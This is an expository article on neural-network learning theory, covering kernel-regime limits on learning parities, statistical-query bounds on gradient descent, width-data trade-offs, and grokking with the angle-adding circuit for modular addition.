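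Some neural networks behave much like this learner, except that every training example has a vote. In the kernel regime, the weights barely move during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, give very wide layers and large initial weights as typical causes. The features inside the network then stay roughly as the random start made them, and training only fits how much each one contributes to the output. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, derive the form of the result. Apart from the network's initial output, which is usually set aside, its output on a new input x is

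f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_N K(x, x_N).

Here x₁ to x_N are the training inputs, and the kernel K measures how similar the untrained network's features are for two inputs. Training determines only the coefficients a₁ to a_N. For a yes-or-no rule, the sign of f(x) is the answer.

The N training labels give N equations for the N coefficients. With the usual kernels and no repeated inputs, these equations always have a solution, so a sufficiently wide network in this regime can fit any labels.

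For fully connected networks with a standard random start, K is rotation-invariant. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) defines this to mean that K depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and on their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Strings of n values +1 or −1 all have the same length, and the dot product of two such strings depends only on how many bits differ. Every bit therefore counts equally towards similarity, whatever the training answers are.

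Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short argument for how much data such a model needs. Once the training inputs are fixed, f is always a weighted sum of the same N functions, so it lies in a space of at most N dimensions. The possible targets are all parities of k bits out of n, and their number is "n choose k". Over random inputs, each has zero correlation with every other, so they behave like perpendicular directions of length 1. The shares of these directions that fit inside an N-dimensional space add up to at most N. An average squared error of e or less across the parities therefore requires

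N ≥ (1 − e) × (n choose k).

For fixed k, the right-hand side grows like nᵏ/k!. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 parities of three bits and about 10 billion of ten, so 10,000 examples can capture at most about half of a typical three-bit parity and about a millionth of a typical ten-bit one. The bound applies even if the experimenter picks the inputs cleverly, as long as they do so before seeing the answers.

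Hsu's count doesn't help with the parity of all 50 bits, because there is only one such parity. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) finds that any rotation-invariant kernel needs nearly half of all possible inputs as training data to bring the error on this parity close to zero.

### Steps in the learning curve

According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, if the number of examples is well above nˡ and well below nˡ⁺¹, the model learns only the best degree-l polynomial approximation to the rule. Its squared error therefore falls in steps as the training set grows, with one data threshold for each degree.

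In the three-bit majority, ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, the sum of the three single-bit terms has the right sign for every input. A kernel model learns these terms once it has many more than n examples. Its accuracy can then reach 100%, although the squared error is still ¼. The three-bit parity has no terms of degree one or two, so the model's output on new inputs stays near zero and its accuracy near chance until the number of examples approaches n³/6.

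This theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, that K depends only on the dot product and gives some weight to every degree, and that the number of dimensions and the number of examples grow to infinity together. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) extends the steps to random bit strings for sufficiently smooth kernels. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) proves a limit on the degree for a wide range of input distributions and kernels, even without noise. Extra layers do not remove the limit, because the kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth. But with only 30 or 50 bits, the steps may not be sharp.

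*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compared the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide four-layer network with an ordinary two-layer network on parities. A model that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1.

| Bits | Parity of | Possible parities | Examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
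| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

The kernel's error fell appreciably only in the one row with more examples than possible parities. Each figure is the median of just three runs, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. The kernel can learn other functions well. On smooth cosine waves with 5,000 examples, its error was about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network.

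Lippl and Stachenfeld prove a similar restriction for inputs made of symbols, assuming that similarity depends only on how many symbols two inputs share. For a pair of symbols, the output of a kernel model is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b),

and the last term exists only for pairs in the training set. That term allows the model to fit any training answers. On a new pair it is absent, which leaves one value for each symbol, added together. This is enough to add two hidden quantities. It is not enough to work out whether two items belong to the same group, even when the training pairs settle the matter (A matches B and B matches C, so A matches C). Modular addition does not reduce to such a sum either, and kernel models run into trouble there too.

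### When the features can change

The ordinary network in Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiment had a similar number of examples, but training could change its features. The nearest-neighbour learner shows why this matters so much. If it compared only the ten bits that determine a ten-bit parity, its accuracy would rise from 50% to more than 99.99% with the same data. Those bits have 1,024 possible patterns, so 10,000 examples contain each pattern about ten times on average.

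In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks of 512 neurons on a parity of 4 bits out of 35, using gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. The output had no correlation with the rule until the training set reached a critical size, above which the correlation rose abruptly. Only 9 of the 512 neurons were then strongly correlated with the rule, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant bits than on the other 31. In the infinitely wide limit, where features cannot change, the correlation grew only gradually with more data.

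Göring and colleagues explain the jump as a self-reinforcing process. Neurons that happen to start slightly better aligned with the rule receive larger updates, which align them further. As these neurons reduce the error, the others receive a weaker signal, and weight decay pulls them back towards zero. A simplified theory in which each neuron responds only to the average of the others predicts the jump but underestimates how fast the error falls afterwards. Adding an adjustable scale for each input bit made the theory match the measured error closely. The work covers only two-layer networks and rules with few relevant inputs.

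A network that can change its features may still not find the right ones. A parity has no smaller terms to learn first, and *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) notes that examples of a parity look like random noise until the learner has found the relevant bits. With too little data, a network can therefore fit its training set using features unrelated to the rule. This probably happened to the MLP trained on a million examples.

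Theorists have proved that learned features have advantages over fixed ones on several families of rules, but most of the proofs assume a particular input distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) proves an advantage that holds for every input distribution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that fully connected networks of limited size need on the order of n^(k/2) examples to learn a parity of k out of n bits, where a fixed kernel needs nᵏ.

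The advantage of feature learning depends heavily on the task. In the supplement to their paper, Mingard and colleagues note that kernel models often generalise about as well as trained networks on standard image data. They therefore doubt that feature learning is the main reason large networks generalise at all. That seems reasonable for photographs, but on parities of a few bits, feature learning raises accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

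### Harmful and benign overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a learner fits the noise in its training data. Suppose a yes-or-no rule is so smooth that the nearest training example always has the same correct answer, but 20% of the training labels are wrong. A nearest-neighbour learner copies the errors, so its test accuracy is 80% instead of 100%, which is still far better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, but test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew, and it fell to chance only when all the labels were random.

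Every label in a parity task is correct, so chance test accuracy cannot be the result of fitting wrong labels. For a kernel model, however, the part of the rule above the learnable degree has the same effect as random noise in the labels, according to Misiakiewicz and Montanari's formula for the test error. With 10,000 examples of 50 bits, the labels of a ten-bit parity are in practice equivalent to random labels for such a model.

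Sometimes an exact fit to noisy labels does little harm, which researchers call benign overfitting. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain it by splitting the fitted function into a smooth part, which is the best low-degree approximation to the rule, and a spiky part, which makes up the difference at each training example and is close to zero almost everywhere else. The spiky part can be so narrow because, in high dimensions, a new input is not especially similar to any single training example, so a correction for one example hardly affects it.

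When the rule has low degree and the labels are noisy, the smooth part fits the rule and the spikes fit the noise, so the noise barely lowers test accuracy. For a ten-bit parity, the smooth part is nearly zero and the spikes account for the whole fit, so training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is at chance. Near one of the steps in the learning curve, the separation between the smooth part and the spikes can break down and test error can peak, as in double descent.

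How much of this applies to neural networks in general is unsettled. Classical learning theory guarantees similar training and test error when a model can fit only a limited class of functions, and the random-label experiments show that large networks are not limited in this way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) why a tighter guarantee of this type would not help with noisy labels. If even the best possible predictor is wrong on a fraction q of new examples, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q between training and test error, however much data it has.

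According to many newer explanations, training selects a simple function among all those that fit the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good test accuracy, so these explanations rest on an unstated assumption about the world. The result on kernel models makes such an assumption explicit. The model selects the exact fit with the smallest norm, a measure of size that penalises high-degree terms, and this fit generalises well if the rule has low degree. For a ten-bit parity, which has high degree, the smallest-norm fit is nearly zero on almost every new input.

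## How many examples pin down a rule, and how many a network needs

Suppose a learner knows that the answer is the parity of three bits out of 50, but not which three. It starts with 19,600 candidate rules and discards each one that gives the wrong answer on a training example. To answer a new question, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

A wrong candidate agrees with the correct rule on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The learner's accuracy is 100% if it picks the correct rule and 50% if it picks a wrong one.

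| Training examples | Wrong candidates left, on average | Chance of picking the correct rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 612 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 19 | 5% | 53% |
| 12 | 4.8 | 21% | 60% |
| 14 | 1.2 | 58% | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 86% | 93% |
| 18 | 0.07 | 96% | 98% |

Accuracy jumps from near chance to near-perfect over a span of about eight examples, without a neural network or any training. The jump happens around log₂ 19,600, or about 14 examples, because each example eliminates about half the remaining candidates, and 14 halvings reduce 19,600 to roughly one. A parity of ten bits out of 50 has 10 billion candidates, but the jump would come at only about 33 examples and would be no wider.

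The jump is this sharp because a wrong parity is no better than guessing. For other rules, wrong candidates can do better than that. If the rule is the majority vote of three bits, a candidate with two of the correct bits agrees with it on 75% of inputs, and a candidate with one correct bit on 62.5%. Such candidates take more examples to rule out, and they raise accuracy until then. After 10 examples, the learner is right roughly 60% of the time. After 18, it still has about 1.5 wrong candidates on average, compared with 0.07 for parity. Its accuracy therefore rises earlier and more gradually than it does for parity.

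### Rules that start with unequal weight

A learner can also favour some rules before it sees any data. A prior gives each rule a probability, and the learner picks among the rules that fit the data in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose the correct rule has prior probability P and each wrong rule is right on half of the inputs. After m examples, the total weight of the wrong rules that still fit has shrunk from nearly 1 to about 2^−m. The correct rule holds half of the remaining weight when 2^−m equals P, or m = log₂(1/P).

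To identify a rule with prior probability P, a learner needs about log₂(1/P) bits of evidence, and each yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. The learner needs about 10 examples if the rule's prior probability is one in a thousand, and about 20 if it is one in a million. A learner with no preference among the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits needs all 128 examples, which is the complete table.

### The prior of an untrained network

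The random networks of Mingard and colleagues provide a prior of this kind, in which a rule's probability is the share of networks that compute it. This probability fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the rule's complexity in bits, estimated by compression. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network's rule was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

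With starting weights eight times larger, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But a function's probability no longer fell fast enough with complexity to offset the growing number of functions, so random networks mostly computed complex ones. As a result, these networks did worse on simple rules after training.

Mingard (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found a similar regularity across several kinds of network and data. Apart from the few most likely functions, a function's prior probability was inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. For functions of seven bits, this gives the function of rank R a probability of about 1/(89R), so learning it takes log₂ R + 6.5 bits of evidence. A learner that knew in advance that the rule was among the R most likely functions,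 and treated them all equally, would need log₂ R bits. A learner with the Zipf prior needs only 6.5 bits more, whatever R is, and doesn't have to know R in advance. Mingard also proved that priors with a slower, power-law decline lead to poor generalisation.

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random until they fit, so its results could differ from this prior. Mingard compared the two on images of handwritten digits, using a theoretical approximation for the random draws. With 10,000 training images, both methods produced the same labelling of 100 test images about half the time, and that labelling had one error. The agreement was weaker for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the random-draw learner misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time and trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard attributes such differences to feature learning,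 which a prior over untrained networks cannot capture.

The bias can also make the correct rule harder to learn. Mingard studied a two-layer network whose first-layer weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, so each hidden unit checks whether certain bits have certain values. This network needs 2^(k−1) hidden units to compute the parity of k bits. With four input bits, the parity of all four has a prior probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Learning it would take about 35 bits of evidence, but the complete table has only 16 entries, which is all a learner without any bias would need.

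More data can make such a learner worse. The 16 answers for the four-bit parity, with inputs in counting order, are 0110 1001 1001 0110. After the first four, the simplest continuation for this network repeats 0110 and gets four of the remaining 12 right. After the first eight, it repeats 0110 1001 and gets all the remaining eight wrong. In experiments with seven-bit inputs and random training sets, test accuracy on six-bit and seven-bit parities never rose above chance, and on the seven-bit parity it fell as the training set grew. Weight decay helped with parities of up to four bits. A short program can calculate any of these parities, so a rule that is simple by one standard may be extremely complex for a particular network.

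### The perceptron with binary weights

Physicists calculated a jump like this in 1990 for a simple neural network called a perceptron, which adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and returns the sign of the sum. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1, and a second perceptron of the same kind supplies the correct answers. Györgyi, and separately Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, found that, in the limit of many weights, a learner choosing among all the weight settings that fit the examples jumps to perfect generalisation at about 1.245 examples per weight.

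A counting argument explains most of this number. With N weights there are 2^N candidates, and each label supplies at most one bit, so the learner needs at least one example per weight to identify the right candidate. It needs more than that because many wrong candidates are partly right. Adding up the expected number of wrong candidates that fit every training example, at each level of similarity to the true rule, shows that about 1.45 examples per weight are enough. This overestimates the number needed, because a few unusual training sets that leave very many wrong candidates inflate the average. In the same count, the last wrong candidates to be ruled out are right on about three quarters of new inputs, so accuracy is already well above chance before it jumps.

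In 2025, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to two-layer networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They studied the best possible learner when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. This learner also has a sudden transition, from recovering only certain combinations of the weights that generated the answers to starting to recover the individual neurons. They caution that practical training methods may struggle to find the better solution.

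### Why gradients carry so little signal

On pointer value retrieval, trained networks can fall far short of an ideal learner. Suppose the ideal learner knows that each pointer selects four of the ten digits and that the answer is the last digit of their sum, but not which digits each pointer selects. There are 210 possible selections for each pointer, and each example with that pointer rules out about nine tenths of the wrong ones. A hundred examples are enough for nearly perfect accuracy, while the MLP that Zhang and colleagues trained was at chance with a million. Knowing the form of the rule saves the ideal learner little data, since it would need only 30 more bits of evidence to handle a billion times as many candidates.

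For parity, a fast method can get close to the ideal. As Zhao explains, a parity is a linear equation modulo 2. Each of the 50 bits has an unknown coefficient, 1 if the bit belongs to the parity and 0 if not, and each training example gives one equation. Slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to solve for all the coefficients by elimination. The method fails if some answers are wrong. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that the running time of every known algorithm for that case grows at least as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of input bits and k the number that matter.

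Gradient descent does not solve equations. It adjusts each weight according to an average over examples, and for a parity this average barely depends on which bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, work this out for a single neuron that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the correct answer y times the output. The gradient for the weight on bit i is then, apart from its sign, the average of

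y · xᵢ · (1 if the sum of all the bits is positive, 0 if not).

If y is the parity of four bits out of 51 and bit i is one of the four, then y · xᵢ is the parity of the other three, because xᵢ² = 1. Otherwise, y · xᵢ is a parity of five bits. The last factor in the gradient is a majority vote over all the bits, so the gradient measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with a parity of three or five bits. Using the known coefficients of the majority function, the average gradient is about 0.0011 in size for the four relevant bits and 0.00007 for the others.

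The relevant bits stand out only in a very precise average. A single example contributes 1, −1 or 0, so an average over m examples fluctuates by about 0.7/√m. The fluctuations shrink to the size of the signal only at about 380,000 examples, and identifying the four bits reliably takes more than ten times as many. An ideal learner would need about 18 examples to choose among the 249,900 candidates.

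In general, the signal shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reports that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient, with batches of about n^(k−1) examples, learns a parity in a number of steps proportional to log n.

### The statistical-query limit

Changing the neuron or loss cannot remove this difficulty as long as the learner relies on noisy averages. The statistical-query model describes such learners. In each query, the learner asks for the average of some quantity over all inputs and their correct answers, and the reply may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Each entry of a gradient is the answer to one query, and averaging over m examples gives a tolerance of about 1/√m.

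Like Hsu's bound for kernels, the limit follows from the zero correlation between different parities. For any query whose values lie between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with the query larger than τ. The reply could be the same for all the others, which would not help the learner tell them apart. One query can therefore rule out at most about 1/τ² of the "n choose k" candidates.

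*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* turns this argument into a bound for neural networks. With r weights, T training steps and m examples, training can succeed with probability δ for every k-bit parity only if, leaving out logarithmic factors,

r × T × m ≥ ½ × δ × (n choose k).

More data, a larger network, longer training or more luck can each help satisfy the bound, but satisfying it does not guarantee that the network will learn the rule. For a parity of ten bits out of 50, the right-hand side is about 5 billion when δ is close to 1. A network with 100,000 weights, trained for six steps on 10,000 examples, would meet the condition but almost certainly learn nothing useful. The bound is more informative about how the required resources grow with n and k than about any particular network.

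The proof also assumes that the errors in the gradients can take the least helpful values within the tolerance. In real training, the errors come from actual examples, which can carry more information. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that no theorem extends such bounds to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They give a problem where the statistical-query argument predicts that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the input size, but gradient descent needs only about the logarithm of that size. They also cite a very unnatural network, designed for the purpose, on which gradient descent carries out elimination and so learns parities. For some rules that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, though, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves that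 a modified gradient method nearly reaches the statistical-query limit.

### Slow progress behind a flat curve

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary networks come to the limit. They trained 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every step used fresh random examples, so the networks could not overfit. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which a fifth or more of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. A small transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. On these small tasks, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, as the limit suggests, but it grew faster on larger inputs.

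Most accuracy curves stayed flat for a long time and then rose steeply. Two results are evidence that the networks were not searching at random for the right bits, although the curves look as if they were. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar times even when their training examples differed.

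The weights on the relevant bits drift slowly and steadily in one direction, while noise pushes all the weights back and forth. Over t steps, the drift grows in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and could see this progress while the loss was still flat.

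A simplified network shows why accuracy then rises so quickly. It divides the input into three groups, each containing one relevant bit, calculates a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums together. If training uses the exact average gradient, only the weights on the relevant bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. When all of them start at 1, their common value v follows

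dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t).

The weight v takes 90% of the available time to grow from 1 to 10, then grows without limit in the remaining 10%. With 100 bits per group, the 99 irrelevant bits add noise of about ±10 to each sum, so v has little effect on accuracy until it reaches a similar size. Accuracy is about 53% at t = 0.8, 66% at t = 0.9 and 94% at t = 0.95. Barak and colleagues prove that, for parities of three or more bits and large enough inputs, this type of network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training time.

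### Learning a rule in stages

A network can avoid most of this wait if some of the relevant bits are easy to find. In *Pareto Frontiers*, a neuron that starts with large weights on s of the k relevant bits only has to find the other k − s. If s is at most k − 2, its first gradient then needs about n^(k−s−1) examples instead of n^(k−1).

The simpler terms provide this head start in a rule with the staircase property, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The first term correlates directly with the answer, so the weight on x₁ grows early. A neuron that already responds to x₁ can detect x₂ through the second term, and then x₃ through the third.

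The leap of a rule measures how far it is from being learnable one bit at a time. It is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible.

| Rule | Bits that matter | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 |
| Majority of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 |
| Parity of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity of 10 | 10 | 10 |

*Pareto Frontiers* cites evidence from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) that the leap governs how long an MLP takes to learn a rule that depends on a few bits. For a parity, the leap equals the number of relevant bits, k. *RL for Reasoning* cites a conjecture that fully connected networks of limited size, trained on fresh examples, need at least about n^(k−1) steps to learn a parity on n bits, or about n steps if k is 1 or 2. On 50 bits, a three-bit parity would then take about 50 times as many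 steps as a two-bit one, ignoring constant factors. The leap explains why majority and parity differ so much in difficulty for a network even when they depend on the same number of bits, though they are about equally hard for an ideal learner.

### Trading data for width and training steps

When training can't draw fresh examples at every step, it repeats a fixed set, and further passes don't make the average gradient at the starting weights any more accurate. The statistical-query bound also covers this case, but it allows a wider network or longer training to compensate for missing data.

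A wider network can learn from fewer examples because its neurons start out different. Suppose each neuron begins with weights on only ten randomly chosen bits out of 50, and the rule is a parity of four. About one neuron in 1,100 has all four relevant bits among its ten. That neuron needs roughly 125 times fewer examples to pick out the right four than it would if it had weights on all 50 bits. A network with a few thousand neurons probably contains at least one such neuron, and training can then amplify it. *Pareto Frontiers* proves a version of this trade-off between width and number of examples for two-layer networks with sparse starting weights.

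The accompanying experiments consisted of about 200,000 training runs on fixed sets of 100 to a million examples, with networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons. Wider networks learned from less data, succeeded more often and needed fewer steps. Some runs reached perfect test accuracy with far fewer than n^k examples, the number a fixed kernel needs. Starting each neuron with only two nonzero weights helped further. On 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, greater width helped fairly consistently, and sparse starting weights helped on some tasks.

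Barak and colleagues found much less benefit from width when examples were unlimited. On three-bit parities they tried networks with up to three million neurons, and beyond a certain point the extra width mainly prevented unusually slow runs. The two results are compatible because, with unlimited data, an ordinary neuron eventually accumulates enough signal, which makes lucky neurons less important. With a small training set, the lucky neurons may be the only ones that can learn the rule.

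Extra neurons help only if they differ. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) therefore replaces the number of neurons with an effective width, which does not count near-duplicates separately. It derives a minimum effective width for learning a sparse parity, and this minimum falls with more precise gradients or longer training.

Longer training can also make up for missing data, within limits. In the *Pareto Frontiers* experiments, networks with barely enough examples needed many more training steps than networks with plenty. Barak and colleagues saw the same with a network of 100 neurons, and weight decay let it learn from a wider range of training sets. If the decay was too strong, the network could not even fit the training examples. With suitable decay and little data, it fitted them early, but its test accuracy rose only much later.

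## Grokking: test accuracy that jumps late in training

Power and colleagues coined the term grokking for late jumps in test accuracy like the one in their division run. They estimated that test accuracy in that run rose above chance only after about 1,000 times as many training steps as the network needed to fit its training set.

The delay depends on how much data the network has. Power and colleagues found it typical of every kind of table their networks could learn, when the training set was just above the smallest size that worked. On the table of rearrangements of five objects, cutting the training set from 30% of the table to 25% made the networks take five to eight times as long to generalise. They still memorised training sets of every size within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and usually took slightly less time on smaller sets. An explanation of grokking therefore has to cover both why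 the delay occurs and why it fades when data is plentiful.

### A circuit that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one network had learned by the time it generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), each a single training step. They found that the trained network contained a circuit that adds numbers by treating them as angles.

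With modulus 7, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, like hours on a clock, and each step is 360°/7, or about 51°. The number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. Adding these angles gives 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, since 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, so it has to combine those. If A and B are the angles of 5 and 4, the standard identity gives

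cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22,

which is the cosine of 103°. A similar identity gives the sine. The hard part is multiplying a quantity that depends on the first number by one that depends on the second, which no sum of separate contributions from the two numbers can do. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, shows how a simpler network manages it. Each of its neurons adds a cosine for each number and squares the result. The square of cos A + cos B contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Many neurons with suitably shifted angles then cancel everything except the terms for A + B.

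To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). This is highest when C matches the sum. The circuit does the same at several frequencies, where frequency k means multiplying every angle by k, and adds up the scores:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
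| **2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The waves all peak together at the right answer (constructive interference) and largely cancel elsewhere. With a single frequency, modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the runner-up about 2.6.

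Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's scores. Deleting the five key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was slightly harmful. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers of this type use three to eight frequencies, while MLPs with one hidden layer use all available frequencies.

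The same circuit can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every nonzero number. Since 4 = 3⁴ and 5 = 3⁵, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so the exponents add modulo 6 and 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication learns this method. Researchers had missed it in earlier analyses because they looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order instead of over their exponents. The division network of Power and colleagues presumably subtracts exponents.

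*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) proposes that training succeeds if the rule can be computed by transforming each number separately, adding the results and transforming the sum. The rule x³ + xy² + y, which networks failed to learn from 95% of the table, does not have this form. A network with weights chosen by hand can compute rules without this form, so the failure comes from training, not from a limit on what a network can represent.

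### Progress while test accuracy is flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. Their restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its scores, so this loss falls as the circuit becomes useful. Their excluded loss is the training loss when they delete only those five frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for its training answers.

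| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit thus formed over about 8,000 epochs in which test accuracy hardly changed. During that time the memorising weights still affected the scores, and on new pairs their effect was unhelpful or harmful. Test accuracy rose once weight decay had removed most of them. Barak and colleagues had seen similar hidden progress on parities, but here the researchers could identify the circuit that was forming.

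These measurements can be made only after training, because nobody knows which frequencies a network will use until then. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot use the measurements to predict when test accuracy will jump. They attribute the switch to weight decay, which favours the circuit because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. The theory of circuit efficiency develops this idea further.

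### Large weights that shrink slowly

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In their account, solutions that generalise lie near a particular norm w_c, while solutions that only memorise exist at every larger norm. A network that starts with large weights finds a memorising solution nearby. Its training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. With decay strength γ, the norm shrinks from w₀ as

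w(t) = w₀ e^(−γt),

and reaches w_c at t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving the weight decay should double the delay, and starting with small weights should remove it.

Both predictions held in a toy task where one small network learned to imitate another. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on handwritten digits by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. Modular addition doesn't require larger initial weights, because memorising it inflates the weights anyway. When Liu and colleagues held the weight norm at a small value during training, the delay almost disappeared. More data widens the range of weight norms at which a network generalises, which would explain why the delay shrinks as the training set grows. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found that networks trained on addition modulo 97 generalised only within a narrow range of weight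 decay strengths, so too much decay is also harmful.

The formula doesn't account for the training loss opposing weight decay. With the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, decay alone would halve the weights about every 700 steps, but their circuit took 8,000 steps to form. The training loss must have counteracted the decay for most of that time.

Even so, larger tests largely support the predicted scaling. Across 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and parity, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found that the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, and that it grew with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after. The effects are weaker in Kataria's fit, where ten times more weight decay shortens the time to generalise about 4.4-fold and a tenfold higher learning rate shortens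 it about threefold. Kataria pooled runs with different tasks, widths and training fractions, which may have obscured the relationship.

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, add the randomness of training. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter as they shrink. Luo and colleagues picture the initial weights on a thin outer shell, the memorising solutions on a shell inside it, and the generalising solutions in a core at the centre. They calculate the average number of steps from first reaching the memorising shell to first reaching the core. For learning rate η, weight decay λ and batch size b, it is approximately

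(s/(ηλ)) × ln(ρ_M/ρ_G) + c/(bλ) + c₂/λ².

Here ρ_M and ρ_G are the weight norms at which the network reaches the two regions, and s, c and c₂ depend mainly on the task. The first term is essentially the formula of Liu and colleagues, counted in training steps. The other terms are corrections that include the effect of noise.

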